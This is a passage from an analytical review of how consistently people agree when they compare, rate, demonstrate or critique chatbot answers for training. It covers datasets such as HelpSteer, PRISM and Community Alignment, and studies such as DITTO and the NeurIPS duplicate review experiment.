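Even the differences within HelpSteer3-Preference are hard to interpret. Weighted kappa is 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English. Different contractors managed the two groups of evaluators, and those judging general prompts gave stronger preferences (a standard deviation of 2.04, compared with 1.70). Extreme scores increase the disagreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. If both groups disagreed by the same average amount, a kappa of 0.857 in the multilingual group would correspond to about 0.90 in the general group. The researchers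 suggest that one contractor may have trained its evaluators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality.

### Preferences between equally rated answers

HelpSteer2-Preference also offers some evidence that comparisons capture distinctions that ratings don't. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, evaluators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take this as support for the idea that two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is preferable.

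That is plausible on a five-point scale, but the filters make the figure look stronger than it is. Evaluators couldn't call a tie, so someone who saw no difference still had to choose an answer. If three people each choose at random and call their choice slightly better, all three agree 25% of the time. With four evaluators, the researchers can discard one score, and at least three choices match about 63% of the time. With five, at least three always match. HelpSteer2 had an average of 3.41 evaluators per answer, so some of these consistent preferences are probably due to chance.

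### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

In a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, evaluators who were asked again favoured the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

Participants failed to repeat their choice almost a third of the time, even though the study's design should have made consistency relatively easy. Some of these changes may not have been full reversals, because a move to "about the same" also counted as a change. Participants judged answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted. One answer drew on personal facts about the participant and the other didn't, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

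People's agreement with themselves limits their agreement with each other. Suppose Priya would choose answer B with probability p₁ each time she saw a pair, and Tom would do so with probability p₂. If their choices are independent, then

agreement between them = average self-agreement − (p₁ − p₂)²

The squared term can't be negative, so the rate at which two people agree with each other can't exceed the average of the rates at which they agree with themselves. If both choose B 80% of the time, each repeats a choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and they agree with each other just as often. If Tom instead chooses A 80% of the time, p₁ and p₂ differ by 0.6, and agreement between the two falls by 0.6² = 36 percentage points, to 32%.

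With two equally common choices, 68% raw agreement is a kappa of 0.36. Evaluators this inconsistent couldn't reach a kappa of 0.8 even if they all wanted the same thing from a chatbot. Aya's 67.4% is almost identical to the retest figure, but the studies are unrelated and the match is a coincidence, so it doesn't show that Aya's evaluators agreed as much as they could.

With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the limit runs from about 57% to 79%, and the true range is wider because each person contributed several choices. Participants may also have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make the limit look too high, or changed their minds for good reasons.

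Filtering can raise published agreement above this limit because it selects pairs on which people happened to agree at the time. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the three kept evaluators agree on which response is better in every training pair, but they would probably reverse some of their choices if they judged those pairs again.

The retest also suggests that some of the discarded disagreement is more likely to be noise than the rest. People repeated only 58.6% of their slight preferences, so a near-tie such as −1, −1, 1 may contain little worth keeping. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences, although with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, a pair scored −3, −1, 2, 3 is more likely to reflect a lasting difference between people, and the filters drop such pairs first. The memory researchers wanted instead to predict the choice of one user at a time.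 They tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with clear preferences, so their reported accuracy doesn't cover the milder preferences, which people repeated less often.

### What evaluators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in unfiltered judgements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's original release left out the most disputed pairs of answers, so the researchers needed its makers' help to publish the individual scores. They called a pair diverging if evaluators preferred different answers, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

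The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each. More than one cause could apply to a pair, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
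| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Evaluators often prefer longer answers, but individuals differ in how much detail they want. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and reasonable people could prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

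The paper concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than evaluators' mistakes, but the table doesn't quite establish this. Its last row counts errors in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, and no row covers evaluators who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. The researchers couldn't detect such mistakes by reading the two answers. Almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so a reader looking for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one. A useful control would be to label pairs on which evaluators agreed and see whether they differ less in these respects.

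Noise alone could produce much of the divergence. If four evaluators shared the same preference on every pair but each reported it only 80% of the time, the rate that would give 68% self-agreement, at least one would dissent on 59% of pairs. That figure isn't directly comparable with MultiPref's 39%, because the definition of divergence excludes mild splits, but it shows that a plausible explanation for a disagreement isn't enough to rule out noise.

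Some evidence suggests that disagreement depends on what the answers contain. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of opinions as well as the average score. Given one pair of answers that strongly divided evaluators and one that didn't, their best models identified the divisive pair 61.5% of the time for MultiPref and 64.8% for HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A model couldn't predict purely random mistakes, so some of the disagreement has a pattern. This could be partly because confusing answers lead to more mistakes, as well as because people's tastes differ.

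Whatever the cause of disagreement between people, an evaluation that always picks a winner hides it. When the researchers used a language model as the judge, it picked a winner about as often in MultiPref's diverging pairs (73.8%) as in pairs with high agreement (73.1%). When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time.

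### Telling evaluators what the user needs

Disagreement about an unclear request should shrink once evaluators know more about the user. "Is coffee good for you?" has a different best answer for someone with high blood pressure, and an evaluator who isn't told who is asking has to imagine someone. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) found in *Contextualized Evaluations* that such requests are common in tests of chatbots. GPT-4o classified 76% of the 3,580 queries they sampled as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some queries in several categories.

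The researchers used language models to generate follow-up questions, such as whether the user has high blood pressure, along with possible answers. They then compared three arrangements. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the evaluators saw these questions and answers. In the second, only the evaluators saw them, and in the third, both did. Each arrangement used 100 examples for each of three pairs of chatbots, and three people judged each example. The table gives the average share of judgements that matched the majority.

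| Chatbots compared | No context | Evaluators only | Chatbots and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.67% | 75.00% | 76.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 65.99% | 71.33% | 74.67% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.33% | 74.00% | 74.33% |

Agreement rose in all six cases, by 2.67 to 8.68 percentage points, but only the largest increase was statistically significant. Agreement was low with or without context, because chance alone produces high percentages on this measure. Three people tossing coins would match their majority 75% of the time, since at least two of them always agree. If each called a tie a fifth of the time and otherwise tossed a coin, the figure would be about 65%.

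Some of the improvement may come from the procedure. Evaluators who saw the context had to check whether each answer met each of the user's needs before giving an overall preference. Evaluators without context had no such checklist. Separating the two effects would require a group that saw the same context but gave an overall preference without the checklist.

Part of the increase in agreement came from evaluators agreeing that neither answer was better. For Claude and Llama, ties made up 4% of the majority verdicts without context and 20% when both chatbots and evaluators had it. Evaluators have less reason to choose between two answers when both meet the user's needs.

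Context gives evaluators a particular user to judge for, which removes disagreements about who is asking. Evaluators can still disagree about what that person would want, and context doesn't establish whose tastes are right. Xu and Jurgens point out that these sources of disagreement can interact, because people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. A developer who supplies the missing context may therefore remove some differences between groups along with the ambiguity.

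### Differences between people and countries

Researchers can study those differences only if they know who gave each judgement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records feedback from 1,500 people in many countries, including samples chosen to represent the UK and US populations. Each rating has an anonymous identifier linked to the participant's profile, so researchers can see whether people with similar backgrounds disagree in similar ways. The project encouraged conversations about values and controversies and gave participants no guidelines about what makes a good answer.

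Because participants could apply their own standards, some of the variation may come from different readings of the rating scale. The inconsistent scores for a simple greeting also show that some ratings were not stable preferences. A stricter project would have reduced both problems, but it would also have suppressed some legitimate differences.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested values more directly. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. For most requests, participants chose among a standard chatbot answer and three answers the researchers had prepared. In some sets, one prepared answer leaned towards traditional values, one leaned towards secular values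 and one fell in between. Other sets contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security in a similar way.

In every country, average preferences clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly in each direction. Nationality would therefore only partly predict which answer someone wanted. The researchers created these contrasts deliberately, so the survey doesn't measure how often people's values lead them to disagree when comparing ordinary chatbot answers.

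Ordinary answers contain much less to disagree about. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models and found that nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. When a model produced four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one reflected a concern with security 30% of the time.

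When the available answers are too similar, comparing them can't reveal some of the evaluators' preferences. Suppose two grieving users ask for comfort, and only one wants an answer that speaks to her faith. If both available answers are secular, the two users may well agree on the kinder one. They do agree about those two answers, but the religious user couldn't choose the kind she wanted. Even in PRISM, which the researchers consider the most diverse open dataset of its kind before theirs, the answers were too similar for standard training methods to learn these preferences.

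Their remedy is to ask one model for four answers at once and tell it that the answers should represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a security-minded answer from 30% to 53%. They used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single set instead of relying on two or three votes. More varied answers will probably lower measured agreement, even if evaluators are just as careful, because the answers will differ in ways people care about.

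## How much demonstrations vary between people, and what they convey

The usual view is that demonstrations carry more information than comparisons or ratings but vary more from person to person. For example, a grieving user who wants an answer that speaks to her faith can write one as a demonstration, but she can't show that preference by choosing between two secular answers. Information and variation partly go together, because a format can reveal what one person wants only if people who want different things respond differently. But people also differ in phrasing and writing ability, which reveals little about what they want.

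### Information per judgement

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a comparison without ties carries at most 1 bit and a five-point rating at most 2.32. A demonstration can carry far more. If a writer chose each word of a 20-word reply from 100 plausible words, the reply could carry up to 20 × log₂ 100 bits, or about 133.

Real responses convey much less. An evaluator who gives only 4s and 5s conveys at most 1 bit per rating. One who reports her true preference in 80% of comparisons conveys at most 0.28 bits per comparison. Most of the 133 bits in the written reply would concern phrasing the writer had no strong feelings about.

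It is more useful to ask how much a response reveals about what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to calculate this for any format. They treat all feedback as a choice from a set of options and assume that people are more likely to choose the options they value more. In its simplest form, the model is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

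r(c) is the value, or reward, of the chosen option, and the sum covers every option c′ in the set. β measures how reliably the person chooses better options. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, they almost always choose the best option. With two options and a β of 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Feedback formats differ mainly in the options a person chooses from. In a comparison, these are the two outputs on the screen, while in a demonstration they include everything the person could have produced. The options are less obvious when someone only approves or disapproves of what a robot did. Jeon and colleagues treat approval as choosing the robot's behaviour and disapproval as choosing the behaviour the person expected, because studies have found that people reward and punish robots relative to their expectations.

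Suppose there are four possible replies to the brother who wants a loan: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of help, and a refusal with both. A developer knows that Priya values one of them at 2 and the others at 0, but not which one, so each starts with a 25% probability of being the one she values. β is 1. The table shows what the developer learns if Priya favours the refusal with an offer of help, first in a comparison with the bare refusal and then in a demonstration.

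| Reply | Probability after the comparison | Probability after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with an offer | 44% | 71% |
| Bare refusal | 6% | 10% |
| Refusal with a reason | 25% | 10% |
| Refusal with both | 25% | 10% |

The comparison provides 0.24 bits of information about her favourite reply, and the demonstration provides 0.68, almost three times as much. The comparison provides no evidence about the two replies she didn't see. With 100 possible replies instead of four, both would provide less information, but the demonstration would provide about 12 times as much as the comparison.

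Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the answer can show that the robot should avoid the rug, but not that it should reach the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could have stopped short of the goal but didn't.

They also simulated people teaching a robot to cross 25-by-25 grids over ten rounds of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards quickly and then stopped helping much. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed them further, and using demonstrations first and then comparisons worked best. The simulated people always demonstrated the best path and never contradicted themselves, so these results don't account for the noise and limited skill of real demonstrators.

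### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration identifies one good answer but shows little about how bad the others are. The reply Priya wrote doesn't show whether she would find a bare refusal slightly curt or unforgivable, while her rating of 4 for answer A shows that she finds that answer perfectly acceptable. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't fully solve this, because the model contains β and r only as a product, so a careless person with strong preferences looks the same as a careful person with mild ones. Comparisons have this problem too, unless the developer also asks how much better one answer is.

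A demonstration also depends on what the person can produce. Many people can recognise a good letter of condolence but couldn't write one. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the options a demonstrator considered, so a developer who guesses them wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

Suppose Tom would most like to send a refusal with an offer of help, but he doesn't think of that reply and writes a bare refusal. A developer who assumes he considered all four replies will lower the probability that he prefers the refusal with an offer from 25% to 10%. A developer who knew he had thought of only the other three would leave it at 25%, because his demonstration gives no evidence about a reply he never considered. A comparison would have shown him that reply.

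### Measuring how far demonstrations differ

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, used three distances to measure how much people's texts vary:

- Word distance is the share of words in the two texts that have no match in the other text. Priya and Tom's demonstrations contain 31 words between them and share only "and" and "the", so their distance is 27/31, or 0.87.
- Grammatical distance applies the same calculation to sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun.
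- Distance in meaning uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The researchers applied these measures to four collections of human writing. In the first, ten translators each translated 500 English sentences into German. In the second, ten crowdworkers simplified each of 2,000 sentences. The third has at least five stories by Reddit users for each of 759 prompts, and the fourth has five replies to each of 1,028 short conversations.

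Translations and simplifications varied least. Stories from the same prompt had similar grammar but differed much more in words and meaning. Conversational replies, the closest of the four to chatbot answers, varied most on every measure, and many pairs had no words in common.

Giulianelli and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how many aims a writer could reasonably have. A translator has to convey the original's meaning, but someone asked "How is your day?" can answer the question or dodge it. When the conversation leaves only one sensible aim, people mostly differ in wording. In one exchange, a speaker says he really needs to take a business call, and all the human replies tell him to go ahead. Similarly, ten translators produced six versions of the phrase "reacted cautiously" that differed little in meaning.

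The ranking of the four tasks also depends on how people collected the texts. Only two or three people wrote the five replies to each conversation, so some of them were deliberately varying their own answers. Their instructions also discouraged short, generic replies. Both factors probably increased the variation. Reddit users could read the stories already posted under a prompt, which may have made their own stories more alike.

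None of these distances separates differences between people from variation in one person's writing. Giulianelli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that researchers could collect several texts from one individual. Suppose two replies Priya writes a month apart differ by 0.5 on average, while one of her replies and one of Tom's differ by 0.6. Variation in Priya's own writing could then account for five-sixths of the apparent disagreement.

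### Counting shared content

An older method for evaluating summaries ignores wording. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) breaks each summary into content units, which are pieces of information no longer than a clause. Annotators find these units by comparing several people's summaries of the same material. In one example, six people summarised reports about an executive who left General Motors for Volkswagen. All six mentioned the move, in very different words, but only three said it happened in March 1993.

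Each unit's weight is the number of people who included it, so the move has a weight of 6 and the date a weight of 3. Nenkova and colleagues find that summaries of the same material share a few units, while a very large number appear in only one summary, so people agree on the main points but differ widely on which details to add.

A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for that number of units. Suppose four people write summaries, and two units appear in all four summaries (weight 4) while four other units appear in three (weight 3). A four-unit summary gets the highest total, 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, if it has both weight-4 units and any two of the weight-3 units. Six different summaries reach that total, and some pairs of them share only two of their four units. Replacing one of the weight-3 units with a detail that only one person included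 lowers the total to 12 and the score from 1 to 0.86.

The method can therefore score two quite different summaries as equally good, but it penalises unusual choices. A unit that only one person included may be a trivial detail from a weak writer or an important point that everyone else missed. Nenkova and colleagues note that the weights assume all the writers are equally capable. They also cite a 1961 finding that the same person may pick different sentences for a summary at different times, so some units probably get a low weight by chance.

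### Separating wording, skill and judgement

Comparing content units removes differences in wording, but it doesn't show whether the remaining differences come from skill or judgement. The most direct way to find out is to ask people to judge each other's demonstrations without saying who wrote them. If Tom would happily send Priya's reply, the two demonstrations probably differ only in wording or in what came to mind that day. If he prefers her reply to his own, he may have lacked the skill or the idea. If he rejects it because he thinks it would provoke an argument, they disagree about how to treat the brother.

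VariErr NLI used a similar procedure, in which evaluators judged whether each other's explanations were valid. But this makes each demonstration another output to rate or compare, so the results again depend on how lenient the evaluators are and how the researcher counts ties. Large differences between demonstrations are weak evidence of disagreement until someone has checked whether the writers would accept each other's work.

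### Imitating people who do different things

Variation matters even when every demonstration is good, because some training methods average them. Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle that extends half a metre to either side of its path. Half the demonstrators steer one metre to the left (−1) and half steer one metre to the right (+1). If developers train the robot to minimise the average squared distance between its position a and the demonstrators' positions, the error is

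½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The average squared error is smallest at a = 0, the middle of the obstacle, where it is 1. Passing safely on either side has an error of 2. Even if 70% of people pass on the right, the best position by this measure is 0.4, which still hits the obstacle.

The alternative is to train the robot to predict a probability for every position, choosing the probabilities that make the demonstrations most likely. This only works if the predicted distribution can have more than one peak. A single bell curve would also be centred on the obstacle, but a mixture of two can put one on each side of it. If people's positions vary around each path with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the mixture makes a safe path more than 100,000 times as likely as the collision.

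Language models predict a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, so a model trained on both Priya's and Tom's replies doesn't have to average them. It can reply like Priya sometimes and like Tom at other times. But if 70% of the demonstrations resemble Priya's, a well-fitted model will tend to reply her way about 70% of the time, whoever is asking.

### One robot operator or six

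*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well simulated robot arms learn from one person or several. For each task, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations by remote control, and six operators with different levels of experience gave 50 each.

The table shows how often the robot then succeeded. In Can, it moves a drinks can between bins. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod, and in Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. The basic method imitates the operator's action using only the current situation, while the second also uses a memory of what has happened so far.

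| Task | Method | One operator | Six operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Basic | 95.3% | 86.0% |
| Can | With memory | 100% | 100% |
| Square | Basic | 78.7% | 52.7% |
| Square | With memory | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Transport | Basic | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| Transport | With memory | 71.3% | 65.3% |

The robots never did better learning from six operators than from one, even though the six operators provided 50% more demonstrations. Memory reduced the drop in success on Square from 26 points to six. One possible reason is that a robot with memory can keep track of which approach it has started, so it is less likely to switch halfway. For the results in the table, the robots also had the exact positions of objects. With camera images instead, success on Transport with memory was 72.0% after learning from one operator and 42.0% after learning from six.

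Mandlekar and colleagues also replaced the model that allows several peaks with one that always predicts a single action. On the six-operator data for Transport, this cut the success rate by 58% of its original value, as one would expect from the obstacle example. The experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from differences between operators, since one operator may also use several approaches.

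Differences in skill probably explain much of the gap between one operator and six. The researchers split the six into pairs by experience, with 100 demonstrations from each pair. On Square, robots with memory succeeded 66.0% of the time after learning from the most experienced pair, 45.3% after the middle pair and 39.3% after the least experienced. Isolating differences in approach would have required several operators as skilled as the one in the single-operator data.

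Adding poor demonstrations to good ones can help one training method and harm another. Adding the least experienced pair's demonstrations to those of the most experienced pair raised success on Square from 66.0% to 73.3% for the method with memory, but lowered it from 58.7% to 46.7% for the basic method.

Later robotics research has tried to handle differences between demonstrators. *Learning to Discern* (2023) combines imitation with learning from preferences, and cites earlier work on estimating each demonstrator's expertise and on collecting demonstrations that are compatible with each other. Both aims of that earlier work are sensible when everyone agrees on what the robot should do. But if the demonstrations were advice about a brother's loan, a developer who ranked demonstrators by expertise could mistake Tom's values for a lack of skill, and one who asked for compatible demonstrations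 would discourage him from expressing those values.

### Learning one person's taste from a few demonstrations

A developer can avoid mixing people's demonstrations by training a separate model for each person. Ordinary fine-tuning usually needs far more examples than one user will write, so Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed a method called DITTO that turns a handful of demonstrations into many comparisons. It works as follows:

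1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the person's demonstrations.
2. Have the model write several answers to each of the same prompts.
3. Treat the person's demonstration as better than every answer the model wrote, both now and in earlier rounds. Also treat the model's later answers as better than its earlier ones.
4. Train the model to favour the better text in each pair, then return to step 2.

DITTO uses the model's own answers as what Jeon and colleagues would call the options the person could have written but didn't. These answers serve as the bad examples that demonstrations lack, though nobody has checked that they are bad. If the person would have preferred one of them, DITTO still trains the model away from it. This is more likely with today's models than with Mistral 7B, the small model that Shaikh and colleagues trained.

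The researchers first tested DITTO on 20 authors from existing collections of emails, blog posts and news articles, using seven texts per author for training. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was more like the author's real writing. The researchers then had 16 people each write four emails as demonstrations, two for each of two tasks. These participants later compared emails that different methods generated for two new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each email. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

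| Method | Emails and blogs | News | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant refined | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

DITTO had the highest average in all three tests. Its lead over GPT-4 with demonstrations was not statistically significant for emails and blogs, where DITTO was best for only five of the ten authors. In the user study, each method's figure comes from 128 comparisons but only 32 emails. Each email was compared four times, so one unusually good email could win four times.

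The study gives only weak evidence that demonstrations convey taste better than instructions do. The fairest test compares the two GPT-4 prompts, since both use the same model. The prompt with demonstrations won 66 of 128 comparisons and the participants' own prompts won 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DITTO won 88 comparisons using the same demonstrations that GPT-4 had in its prompt, so its larger advantage comes from the training method or the underlying model.

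Changes to the training method had a similarly large effect in the tests on emails and blogs. With the same demonstrations, DITTO had a win rate of 70.1% in its normal form, 57.3% when the model wrote all its answers at the start instead of writing new ones each round, and 45.8% when the researchers reset the reference point for training after every round. So how much a demonstration conveys in practice depends heavily on how the developer uses it.

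A few demonstrations provided most of the benefit. Compared with training on one text per author, two texts improved the win rate by 5%, three by 11.9% and all seven by 15.4%. Shaikh and colleagues also report that people needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as comparisons to get similar results. Writing an email takes much longer than choosing between two, however, so the reduction in effort is less than tenfold.

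The participants could also start their demonstrations from a GPT-4 draft, and on average their edits changed a little under half of it. Having a draft makes the task easier for people who know what they want but struggle to write it. It may also make different people's demonstrations more alike, because any text they leave unchanged comes from the same model.

It also isn't clear how much of DITTO's success came from learning individual taste. GPT-4's emails contained more stock phrases than DITTO's, such as "hope this message finds you well", which many people dislike. A model trained on anyone's emails might avoid these phrases and be preferred for that reason. The researchers could test this by having participants compare emails from a model trained on their own demonstrations with emails from a model trained on someone else's. If participants had no preference, the demonstrations would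 have conveyed a widely shared dislike of generic writing and little about each person.

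## Agreement on written critiques and on rubrics

Two people who critique the same answer can agree or disagree about how good it is, what is wrong with it, how serious the flaw is, and how to fix it. Agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others.

Suppose the chatbot suggests a third reply to the brother, answer C: "I can't lend you the money because we need a new boiler." Priya and Tom both rate it 2 out of 5. Priya writes, "One line about a boiler sounds like an excuse. Explain it properly." Tom writes, "He'll say the boiler can wait. Take the reason out." Their ratings match, but their critiques conflict, because following either one would make the answer worse for the other person.

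Critics can also notice the same feature and reach opposite verdicts. Answer D is a refusal with three sentences of explanation. Priya would send it because the explanation is thorough, and Tom would reject it for the same reason. A researcher who counted only the features each critic mentioned would record perfect agreement.

Flaws are also hard to count because critics don't list everything they would object to. Suppose an answer has ten flaws that Priya and Tom would both accept, and each of them mentions three at random. On average their critiques share 0.9 flaws, and 29% of the time they share none. Two critiques with nothing in common may therefore come from people who agree completely.

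### Two committees reviewing the same paper

Peer review produces both verdicts and written reasons. In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees without telling either committee about the other. Each committee usually had at least three reviewers, who wrote and discussed reviews, and a chair, who recommended acceptance or rejection.

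In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the committees made opposite recommendations on 23.0% of 882 papers. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have differed on 35.1%, so chance-corrected agreement was about 0.35. These figures count 118 papers as agreed rejections because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees differed on 26.6%, and chance-corrected agreement was about 0.31.

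Author replies and reviewer discussion did little to bring the two committees closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before and 0.586 after. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

The organisers later showed the other committee's reviews to the chairs of disputed papers and asked for comments. They received responses for 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right.

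According to the comments, some committees also disagreed about how valuable a paper was or how much its limitations mattered. In other cases, one committee found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

The conference accepted a disputed paper unless it had a fatal flaw, and it rejected four papers for that reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal but agreed on a remedy. They set conditions together, and the conference eventually accepted both papers.

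Both committees rejected 462 of the same papers, but Beygelzimer and colleagues don't report how often the committees gave the same reasons. In some cases they may have agreed for different reasons, as Priya and Tom did on answer C.

### Finding the same flaw

The committees agreed much less about ethical concerns, which reviewers could flag. Of the 882 duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The committees gave the same answer on about 96% of the papers, but only because they flagged so few. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.11.

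People agree more easily when someone has already named the flaw. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer code. Contractors scored the critiques from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether a critique identified a particular bug, missed a serious problem or included a trivial complaint. They agreed most about whether a critique had identified the particular bug, and often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall.

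The overall judgement is harder because it involves severity. One critique may correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another makes two minor but true complaints. Contractors can agree on these facts and still disagree about which critique is more useful.

Contractors agreed more about which critique was better when another contractor had inserted a bug and described it in writing. The description gave everyone the same flaw to look for. Inserted bugs were also more severe on average than bugs that contractors had found in ordinary answers, which may explain part of the difference. Critic models trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement between contractors was the reason.

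These results come from people judging critiques that someone else wrote, so they don't show whether two people would find the same bug independently. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more highly than independent raters did, so a critic's opinion of which flaws matter may not reliably predict other people's.

A check on ChatGPT's training data suggests that people can agree because they have missed the same flaw. When one contractor had rated an answer "flawless", a second contractor gave it a much lower rating only 6% of the time. Contractors who also read a critique from the model found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the model had flagged as having a problem. The critique may also have persuaded some contractors to accept invalid complaints.

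### Accepting someone else's reason

Researchers can avoid the problem of incomplete lists by asking each critic whether other people's reasons are valid. In *VariErr NLI*, evaluators labelled whether one sentence follows from another, then made 7,732 of these validity judgements in a second round. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that the second round was blind and took place two months later.

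An evaluator who rejects her own explanation after two months probably made a mistake the first time, or has no settled view. If she accepts her own and rejects a colleague's, that is better evidence that the two disagree. The reanalysis uses both rounds to estimate how difficult each item is and how consistently the evaluators differ.

But accepting a reason is a weaker form of agreement than giving it independently. Tom might agree that answer A is curt once Priya points it out, even if he would never have mentioned it. The task also has only three possible labels, and a reason is valid if it supports one of them. When evaluators critique a chatbot's answer, they can disagree about how much each valid complaint matters.

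### Critiques collected for training

NVIDIA collected critiques of chatbot answers for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and filtered them by verdict. Three to five people critiqued each answer in two to ten sentences. They began by stating whether the answer was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, so each critique contained a five-point rating as well as an explanation.

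As with HelpSteer2, the researchers kept only the three critiques with the closest ratings. The remaining critiques therefore agree on the overall verdict by design, but they can differ on everything else. The researchers still wanted critics to find different flaws, and they note that people with similar verdicts may suggest different improvements.

Wang and colleagues say that outliers, such as one person who calls an answer slightly helpful when four others call it perfectly helpful, tend to be mistaken. This is plausible, and they base it on reading some of the early critiques. But like the earlier filters, the rule also discards a lone critic who has found a flaw that everyone else missed.

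A separate group then edited the answers to address the critiques, which introduced disagreement about how to fix the problems. Early in the project, editors often made the changes they thought necessary instead of following the critiques. The researchers called these "bad edits" and collected new ones that followed the feedback. They later trained a model to tell the two kinds of edit apart, using 3,274 answers that had both.

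The editors' own changes shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while the edits that followed the critiques lengthened them by about 33. The researchers suggest that editors had an incentive to cut text because deleting is easier than writing. Some editors may also have thought the answers were too long. The project needed editors to carry out other people's criticisms, so it had a good reason to reject the editors' own changes, but rejecting them also removes any legitimate disagreement between editor and critic.

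Even edits that followed the instructions didn't always address every critique. Each editor wrote a summary of the changes, and a language model checked which critiques the summary covered. The researchers dropped the rest, leaving an average of 2.3 out of a possible three critiques per edit. For some of the dropped critiques, the critic had called the answer perfect and so hadn't asked for any change.

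### Whether a revision meets the criticism

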